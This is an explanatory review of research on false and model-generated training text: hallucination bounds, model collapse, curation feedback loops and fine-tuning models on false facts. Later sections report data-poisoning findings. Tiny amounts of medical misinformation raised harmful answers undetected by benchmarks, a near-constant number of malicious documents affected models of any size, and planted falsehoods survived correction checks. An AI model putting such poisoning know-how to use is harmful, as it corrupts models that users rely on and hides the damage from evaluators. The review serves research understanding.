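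To calculate the reward, they imagined documents of two statements each. In a share ρ of the documents both statements are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the correct facts can use the first statement to tell which kind of document it is reading, and so how much confidence to have in the fact it would otherwise predict for the second. If there are very many possible answers, its loss on the second statement falls by the binary entropy of ρ:

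H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is the uncertainty about the document's truthfulness that the first statement removes. It is 1 bit if half the documents are true (0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale of the Canberra example), about 0.14 bits if 98% are true, and zero if all are true.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles, in which annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. By their figures, finding one false mention raises the chance that another in the same article is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, compared with 100% in the toy model. A single neighbouring mention therefore saves something like 0.0003 bits instead of 0.14, though a long article contains many mentions. The labels appear to record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A correct report that a strike did not take place would then count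 as false, so the clustering may have little to do with errors.

In the training experiments, a small model learned from a set of documents, 99% of which were true. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even after a false first statement. It started to separate true from false documents internally, and to become less confident after a false statement, only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. A simplified version of the network showed how this worked. It compared the answer in the text with the one it had memorised. When the two matched, they partly cancelled out, and a later rescaling step then made the next prediction more confident.

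Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, also behaved as expected. After two false sentences, it assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer to the next question than it did after true ones. This shows that the model continues in the manner of what it has just read, but not that the toy mechanism is the cause.

Ravfogel and colleagues relate their work to the persona hypothesis of Joshi and others (2024), that models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, some truthful and some not. Style can help a model recognise the writer, as with the atlas and the forum post, but the toy model shows that a model can learn to separate true from false documents without stylistic clues. Both ideas suggest that a model could answer like careful writers even if careless ones outnumber them. This helps only where the careful writers are right, and not where encyclopedias and careless posts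 make the same mistake.

In the toy model, the "true" answer for each subject is only the one that appears far more often than any other, and the false answers are random. If the most frequent answer were a popular mistake, the network would memorise it and treat documents that corrected it as unreliable. Random errors are also the easiest kind to detect. In the training runs of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model assigned 59% of the probability to correct answers when the errors were random, but showed no preference for correct answers when the errors followed a single consistent false rule.

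The way researchers detect truth inside a model is also open to doubt. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object to three common assumptions: that true and false are opposite ends of one scale, that what people label true is what the model has learned as true, and that the signal is at the last token of a sentence. They tested several probes on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as a city called Staakess, that a model could not have learned about. Standard probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, and they worked less well on subjects they had not been trained on.

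Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which also allows for "neither", did better on both counts. Shifting a model's internal activity along the direction the probe found also changed the model's answers. Their objection to the usual probes therefore doesn't extend to the idea that models carry some signal related to truth. They define that signal as support in what the model has learned, which may not match the facts. A probe that separates well-known truths from obvious falsehoods has not been shown to work on topics where most of the corpus is wrong.

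### Facts that appear only once

Many facts appear only once in a corpus, such as a date of birth in a short obituary, so a model has no second source to compare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that these facts cause hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

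The argument starts from the fact that new text will contain facts that were not in the corpus, so a good predictor has to reserve some probability for statements it has never seen. A model is calibrated if, on average, its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, and a calibrated model reserves about the right amount. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives that amount as the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Almost all of the reserved probability therefore falls on falsehoods, which gives

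error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the corpus grows and as the number of possible falsehoods per fact increases. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Lowering the temperature does not help here, because no answer has a majority. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 365 dates, choosing the most probable one produces the same wrong date every time.

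The result is narrower than its title suggests. It does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or to facts that appear many times. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does not explain why models have invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound also does not make errors inevitable, since a developer can accept some miscalibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately concentrating probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination. It also found that the weights of the terms in the inequality varied widely between models and datasets, so the formula is a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate.

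Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent falsehoods. Under the same assumptions, any model that makes statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce falsehoods, and more data does not remove the problem. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. One is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes cases where a model works out a new fact from two old ones, as in the experiment on the singer's birthplace. Another is that a "fact" is anything the source contains. For a model trained on Wikipedia, an error in Wikipedia would count as a fact, and a correct statement missing from it would count as a hallucination. The theorem therefore covers only whether a model is faithful to its source, not whether the source is right.

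### Why finished models still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared producing a correct answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. In the judging test, half the answers are valid and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting an answer if it gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that the model's error rate when producing answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus small terms and a term for miscalibration. For birthdays that never appeared in the corpus, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so its error rate there is about 50% and almost all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

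The same inequality covers errors with other causes. DeepSeek-V3, a model released in 2024, repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the spelling shows only one. A related model that wrote out the letters one by one got it right, so the cause was a poor method, not a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues also list false statements in the corpus as a cause but do not analyse it formally. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and they expect models trained on real corpora to make more errors.

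They too deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make a mistake. They argue that finished models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should say that it does not know.

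The link between test scores and guessing is plausible, but the evidence for it is the survey of tests and a proof about the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under the old scoring and another under the new to see whether the second guessed less. Das and Srivastava's result also implies that improving or reducing a model's calibration will not be enough unless the model makes fewer unsupported statements. *Paper close reading*, a forum commentary, points out that the paper's abstract uses "hallucination" specifically to describe models guessing when they are uncertain.

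That sense leaves out errors the model is confident in. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat the same mistake may give it a probability of 95%. It would then pass the 90% threshold and answer, and it would lose the nine points only if whoever wrote the test knew the correct answer.

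## The mathematics of training on a model's own output

If someone publishes a model's wrong answer on the web, a later developer may collect it as training data. The next model then learns from its predecessor's mistakes as well as from people's. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024) popularized the term "model collapse" for the degradation that can follow. Much of the theory concerns models far simpler than a language model, because mathematicians can calculate exactly how such simple models change in each generation.

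### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Two numbers, the mean (centre) and the variance (spread), describe a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to *n* real measurements and then discards them. It draws *n* new values from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on. Each time, it sets the mean to the sample's average and the variance to the average squared distance from that mean.

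The new variance is slightly too small on average. A sample's own average lies in the middle of that sample, so the values are closer to it than to the true mean. The expected shortfall is one part in *n*, and it compounds:

expected variance after *t* generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With samples of 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and under 1% after 500.

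The mean drifts as the variance shrinks. Each sample's average misses the centre of the curve it came from by a small random amount, and nothing corrects these errors in later generations. The expected squared error of the mean grows by exactly as much as the expected variance falls. After 100 generations it has reached 63% of the original variance, so the centre is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the true mean.

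Statisticians can correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays at 100%, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% after 100 generations, because the errors multiply. If one generation makes the variance 50% too large and the next makes it 50% too small, the result is 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), poorer fitting sped up the collapse. The curve collapsed eventually with a standard estimator, but rapidly when the researchers added random noise to the estimates.

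Larger samples slow the loss of variance, and samples that grow fast enough from one generation to the next limit the total loss. If generation *t* draws 100 × t² values, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives a more general proof for samples that grow slightly faster than linearly with *t*.

### How rare items disappear

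A list of items with different frequencies resembles a corpus more closely than a bell curve does. Suppose one item has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the program draws 1,000 items at random. The chance that the item is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the program then sets each item's probability to its share of the sample, a missing item has a probability of zero and can never return. An item that survives with a single copy faces the same risk in the next generation. After ten generations, about 84% of items that started with one expected copy have disappeared, compared with about 18% of those that started with ten.

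A larger corpus does not protect a fact that appears in it only once. If the next corpus is the same size and consists entirely of generated text, the fact's expected number of mentions is still one, and the chance of losing it is still 37%. A language model, unlike this program, assigns some probability to statements it has not seen. But by Kalai and Vempala's argument, almost all of that probability falls on falsehoods, so the model would rarely recover the lost fact.

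If the loop continues, only one item eventually remains. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved in *Lost in Retraining* that an item's chance of being the last one equals its initial share. Copying alone therefore does not reliably favour the majority answer or the true one. In the example of Australia's capital, a loop that starts with 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney has a 30% chance of ending with only Sydney.

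Total collapse takes a very long time in a large corpus. With two answers and 1,000 sentences per generation, it takes about 1,200 generations on average, and that time grows in proportion to the number of sentences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, applied this kind of calculation to roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text and concluded that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But facts mentioned only once start to disappear in the first generation.

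### Three sources of error

All of these losses come from finite samples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two further sources of error: functional expressivity error and functional approximation error.

Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the real distribution. If a program fits one bell curve to the heights of a group of toddlers and adults, the curve peaks at a height that few of them have. The next generation learns from heights drawn from that curve, and drawing a larger sample does not correct the error. Approximation error arises when training fails to find the best version of the model it could reach, for example because it stops too early. Training each model on the previous one's output can pass on all three errors and add to them in every generation.

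### Why keeping old data changes the result

Suppose the program above keeps its original 100 measurements and adds 100 generated values in each generation, instead of replacing its data. At generation *t*, the newest batch is 1/t of the collection, so its random error shifts the overall average by 1/t as much as it would if the batch were the whole collection, and adds 1/t² as much to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the expected squared error of the mean stays below 1.65 times that of the first fit. When the program replaces its data, the expected squared error is 63 times that of the first fit after 100 generations.

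Gerstgrasser and others found the same contrast in experiments, and Kazdan and others proved it for simple models. However, accumulation only preserves what the original measurements contained. Even after a million generations, the program's estimate of the mean is no more accurate than its estimate from the first 100 values. Similarly, the collection keeps any rare item that was in the original data but never gains one that the original data missed.

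### How much fresh real data is enough

A new crawl of the web contains both recent human writing and recent model output, usually without labels to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out what happens to a bell curve fitted repeatedly to such a mixture. Their program starts with real data. In each round it adds a batch of values, some from the real distribution and the rest from the latest fitted curve, then refits the curve to everything collected so far, treating all values alike.

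Let *f* be the fraction of a batch that is real, *b* the size of the batch, and *N* the size of the whole collection once the batch is in it. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

Σ f × b/N = ∞, summed over all rounds.

Each term is the fraction of the whole collection made up of that round's fresh real data. For example, a batch that is 20% real and makes up 10% of the collection contributes 0.02. If the sum is infinite, the mean and variance approach their true values, and the distance between the fitted and true curves approaches zero. If the sum is finite, none of these three results holds.

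The reason is that generated values centre on the current estimate and so repeat its error, whereas real values centre on the truth. A fresh share of 0.02 therefore multiplies the inherited error by 0.98 on average. The product of these factors over many rounds tends to zero only if the fresh shares add up to infinity.

With batches of constant size, batch *t* is roughly 1/*t* of the collection. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the estimate converges. The estimate still converges if the real fraction shrinks towards zero slowly enough. A fraction of 1/ln *t* is enough, but 1/*t* and 1/√*t* shrink too fast. If every batch instead doubles the collection, each new batch is half of the total, and a real fraction of 1/*t* is enough.

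Convergence can be extremely slow. When generated values make up less than half of each batch, the expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with purely real data. When they make up more than half, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/N²ᶠ. The rate changes at half because the error has two parts, and the part that shrinks more slowly determines the overall rate. Random noise from the samples shrinks as 1/N whatever the mixture, while the error carried over from earlier rounds shrinks as 1/N²ᶠ.

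| Generated share of each batch | Growth in the collection needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

These rates also show when detecting and removing generated text would be worthwhile. If less than half of each batch is generated, even perfect detection brings only a limited gain, however much data the program collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, with 90% to 95% generated data and a million values in total, the real values alone were worth about a thousand times as much as the whole mixture.

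### What the bell curve leaves out

In this theory the model has the right form and fits its data perfectly, so the only error comes from finite samples. Turgeman and Tirer also tried the loop on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using small photographs. As long as each batch contained some real images, image quality stayed above its starting level. But when the generated share was large, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest their simple training method and small model may be responsible.

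*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) offers a likely explanation, based on diffusion models that train in each generation on a mixture of fresh real data and the latest model's output. If a generation's training error is small, its effect *m* generations later is (1 − *f*)²ᵐ times its original size, where *f* is the share of fresh data. After ten generations, about 12% of the effect remains with 10% fresh data, and about one millionth remains with 50%. But if every generation adds new errors of at least a certain size, the gap between the model and the real data never closes.

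Keeping all the old data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard assumptions accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed models that would learn the truth from enough real data, yet collapse arbitrarily quickly once generated data is added. These constructions are artificial, but they show that a model's ability to learn well from real data is not enough to prevent collapse when it also trains on its own output.

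A bell curve also contains no obscure facts that could be lost. Every real value helps to estimate the curve's centre, but new pages of human writing can restore a forgotten date of birth only if they mention it. The "truth" in the theorem is the distribution that the real data come from, including any mistakes that human writers make.

### Generated data with a fixed error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion: even 1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main proof concerns linear regression, in which a program learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of features. Real examples follow the correct weights, and generated examples follow slightly wrong ones. With *n* examples and *d* features, where *n* is much larger than *d*, the error on real data is approximately

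σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the random noise in the examples, *p* is the generated share, and c² is the average squared gap between the generated answers and the correct ones. The first part shrinks as *n* grows, but the second does not depend on *n*. With unlimited data, the program learns a weighted average of the two rules, so its error is *p* times the gap between them and its average squared error is p²c².

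With 1% generated data, the floor is only one ten-thousandth of c². If c² equals the noise, the floor becomes as large as the rest of the error at 10,000 examples per feature, compared with 100 per feature when 10% of the data is generated. "Strong" therefore means that collapse occurs at any constant share of generated data, and does not imply that the damage is large.

This result does not contradict that of Turgeman and Tirer, because the generated data differ. Dohmatob and colleagues studied a single round of training on generated data whose error never changes. In the bell-curve loop, each generator is refitted with new real data added, so later batches contain smaller errors. The fixed-error assumption better suits mistakes that persist from one model to the next, such as a misconception they all inherit.

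The same formula applies to human writers who consistently give wrong answers, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that deviate from the real distribution. But the proof assumes that the model cannot distinguish good examples from bad. A language model that identified unreliable documents, as in the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, could avoid some of the averaging.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small neural networks. In one experiment on handwritten digits, improvement slowed and then levelled off as the generated share rose. In another, a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned more slowly when some of the simple children's stories it trained on were generated. Dohmatob and colleagues expected its progress to plateau eventually, or at least to become very slow.

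### One real data point in every generation

In a 2026 paper in Physical Review Letters, Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single data point from outside the loop can keep it from collapsing, which seems like the opposite of strong collapse. The proof covers exponential families, a large class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss.

Without outside data, standard fitting leaves the expected average of the sample unchanged from one generation to the next. The actual average drifts at random, and once it reaches a value that leaves no variation, it stays there. For a coin, this means every toss comes up heads or every toss comes up tails. Including one real toss in each generation pulls the model slightly back towards the real distribution, which is enough to keep it from getting stuck even if the generation also contains millions of generated tosses.

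King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* and an article by Foffano with the same title as the paper, *Lost in Retraining*, describe the remedy as a single data point. The paper's equations, however, include one real data point in every generation, and adding one only at the start would not work.

A model can also avoid collapse in this sense and still be far from the truth. Suppose the real coin is fair. The paper's formula implies that with one real toss per generation, the fitted probability of heads eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Keeping it typically within about 5 percentage points of the truth takes about 50 real tosses per generation, however many generated tosses there are.

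A prior, which is an assumption built in before training about which values are plausible, can also prevent collapse by pulling estimates away from extremes. Without outside data, though, the loop eventually reflects the prior and loses what the original data contained. In some models, the pull is too weak to prevent collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues showed that the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events, still fell to zero with one common type of prior, but a little outside data prevented this. They add that large neural networks work under very different conditions from the simple models in the proof.

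### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it as an increase in error on real data: a disastrous increase, any increase at all, or an increase without limit. Four define it as a change in the model's output: variety vanishes, rare cases disappear, distinct groups vanish or merge, or the model produces things that never occur in real data. The eighth defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

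These differences can lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and others cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

The theoretical results above differ in the same way:

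| Source | Old data | Real data after the start | Meaning of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with replacement | Discarded | None | Variance vanishes | Collapse is certain |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | An unlabelled share of each batch | The estimate does not converge to the truth | No collapse if fresh shares sum to infinity |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Single round of training | A fixed share of the data | More data stops reducing the error | Collapse at any constant share of generated data with a fixed error |
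| Jangjoo and colleagues | Discarded | None, or as little as one item per generation | Variety vanishes | One outside item can prevent collapse, and so can some priors |

Whether a loop that keeps its old data but receives no new real data has collapsed depends on the definition. Its error stays bounded, so it has not collapsed if collapse means that error grows without limit, but it has collapsed by Turgeman and Tirer's standard because it never reaches the truth.

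Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is the realistic case, since existing data remain on the internet after a model is trained. They do not expect a catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare cases and say it is unclear how many or how quickly. Some of them also wrote the earlier studies in favour of accumulation, so their judgement of what is realistic is not independent. Developers also discard most of the data they collect, as the filtering figures for Common Crawl showed. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a middle case, in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. Error appeared to stabilise in experiments on this case, but they knew of no proof that it does.

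### Selection inside the loop

The analysis so far assumes that every generated item has the same chance of entering the next training set. In practice, developers and users choose which items to keep.

Temperature is one form of selection. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raises an answer that 60% of writers give to 69%. If each later model learns from its predecessor's output and uses the same temperature, that answer reaches 84%, 96% and 99.8% in the next three generations. Unlike random copying, this process always increases the initial majority's share, and even unlimited data would not stop the minority answer from disappearing.

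People also choose the outputs they like. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge one, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated training on such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assumed that a person sees several outputs and is more likely to pick those with a higher "reward", a measure of how much people like them, and that the next model trains on the picks. They proved that the average reward rises and differences in reward disappear, until only the most preferred of the original outputs remain.

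The answer people prefer most may be false. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a more appealing false one 10% of the time. People see many outputs at once, and are 1.5 times as likely to pick any given copy of the false answer. Each round of selection and retraining then multiplies the odds in favour of the false answer by 1.5. The correct answer falls to 54% of outputs after five rounds, 13.5% after ten and less than 0.3% after twenty. If a verifier favoured correct answers by the same factor, a correct answer that started at 10% would rise to 86.5% after ten rounds. But selection cannot produce a correct answer that the model never gives.

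Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a generator of small images in ten categories. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated curator picked 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. When the curator favoured aeroplanes, the other categories dwindled until the output was almost all aeroplanes. In another experiment, the curator favoured images that a separate program classified with high confidence, whatever the category. The categories' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, because the program classified some categories with higher confidence than others.

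When two thirds of the training data were real, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model repeatedly retrained on such a mix can drift from the real data. When each curated sample is chosen from four outputs, this limit holds only if curated data make up less than a quarter of the training set.

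On the web, a developer filters a model's output and then the public decides what to share. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a loop like this in which curated output comes to dominate the data. If the developer and the public have some favourites in common, only those survive, so an accurate but dull answer could disappear even if one side valued it highly. If they have none in common, the developer's favourites survive because the developer filters first and the public can only choose among them.

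Models also learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the theory to several models whose users may want different things and finds that stronger curation of a model's data does not necessarily bring that model closer to its own users' preferences.

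## Experiments with false, contradictory and low-quality training text

Proofs about coin tosses and bell curves do not show how training on false text affects a language model. Researchers can study this by training a model on true and false statements they have written themselves, so that they know how often each occurs, and then checking which ones the model favours.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

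In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained language models on correct and wrong solutions to the same mathematics problems. The main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style favoured the correct ones.

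To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written for a problem (12 on average when errors were random) and compared their combined probability with that of the correct solution:

share for the correct solution = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%, because half the training solutions to each problem were correct. This is true however many forms the errors take, because the formula adds them all together.

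When the training errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of this probability to the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the two solutions were equally long. (Shorter text tends to get a higher probability whether or not it is true.) Smaller models did not assign more probability to correct solutions in this experiment, even when the errors were random. But their scores may be too low, because small models also assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training.

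Models preferred a consistent error even when it had only a modest majority in the training data. They chose the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose by replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals.

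In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, the training text chose among the possible errors in different ways. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how far off the wrong answer was, so a model could learn which error to expect. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
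|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |

The correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could easily predict the error, but this does not show that the model came to favor the false system. When compared only with the wrong answer in the training text, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability. The overall share was low because of other wrong answers. The model may have become less confident in its arithmetic, but the data Krestnikov saved are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

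Krestnikov also reports an exception, a rule that added the same amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. This rule was as consistent as the others, but a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a model will give an error as much probability as the correct solution, and it is not clear for which kinds of consistent error it will.

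### Why the usual test exaggerates

Researchers often compare a correct answer with a single wrong one and count how often the model gives a higher probability to the correct one. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. It passes every such test, even though half of the answers it samples will be wrong.

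In this pairwise test, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution on 87.4% of problems, 37 points above chance, whereas the full share was only 9 points above chance. Krestnikov isolated the effect in a very small model by training it with two false rules, picked at random for each problem, instead of one. The pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%. An earlier version of the paper presented that rise as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument, so the paper's title refers to a possible explanation that its experiments do not support.

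Scattering errors across many different wrong answers still affects the answers people see. Each wrong answer can then be less probable than the correct one, so a model sampled at a low temperature can favor the correct answer even when it has no preference for the truth. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable continuation, they solved 52.8% of the test problems if trained with random errors and 35.5% if trained with consistent errors.

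### False text added to otherwise sound training

Developers often update a finished model by training it on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when some of that text contradicts facts the model already has. They wrote true and false versions of 52 facts in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and academic papers. For example, the false versions gave Marseille as the capital of France. They trained four sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5, on different mixtures of these texts.

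When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time. Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not make the models more uncertain. A model often kept its preference for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly. Well-known, concrete facts were more vulnerable than specialised ones, which is surprising if appearing often in the original corpus protects a fact.

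The additional training text covered only these facts, so 10% false text here is very different from 10% false text in a web corpus. The effect of a false claim about France's capital depends mainly on the other text about France's capital, however large the rest of the corpus is. This may be why small amounts of misinformation can matter on specialised subjects. Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. NYU Langone, the health system where the research team works, reported that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and that popular open benchmarks did not detect the affected models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the rise in harmful answers as 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. Souly and others (2025) found that the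 number of malicious documents needed to affect a model was nearly constant across model sizes.

### When correcting the answer is not enough

A developer who finds a false belief in a model can train the model on the correct fact, then check the result by asking the question again. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, showed that this check can miss a lot of damage. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a thousand statements for each country, and matching models on the true versions. They then used each model's knowledge in a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed program picks the card that best fits the answers.

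After the false training, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the program picked it only 3% to 21% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. Part of the gap between the comparisons and the game comes from the game's rules, which allow for one wrong answer out of seven. But learning to complete a sentence with a false name had also not fully changed how the models used the fact. Even on single questions that separated the false capital from the true one, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42% of the time.

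Correction produced the opposite problem. Tian and Rizoiu further trained models in which false statements had replaced the true ones, this time on the true statements. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in the game the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models trained on the same true statements, without any earlier training on false ones, reached 88.4%.

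The model had mostly lost the false belief. Out of 825 games, only 25 ended with the false capital, while in 696 the model preferred the true capital on every direct question but still picked wrongly in the game. The training history seems to have damaged the model's ability to use the fact. This result comes from three runs of a single model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7%. In two other model families, correction also harmed models that had never been trained on false statements, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the falsehoods there.

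The same paper examines a real rumour from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which the posts made up less than 2%. Of the models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

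Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so someone checking for the false number would have missed more than half of them. To find out which part of the text led models to repeat the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that combined the correct count of 24 with the false wording "arrests for arson". Models trained on these passages produced the claim of arson arrests in 58% of their answers. A fact-checker who confirmed only the number would have let the misleading passages into the corpus.

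### Learning which sources to trust

False text would do less harm if models learned less from sources that had already proved unreliable. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that a model can judge a document by which statements appear together in it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can also apply its judgement of a source to new material from that source.

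In one experiment, researchers invented aliases for famous people and trained a model to answer questions about them. Other training sentences defined the aliases, for example by stating that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while those from the other never did. In a second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions and answers about them. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source.

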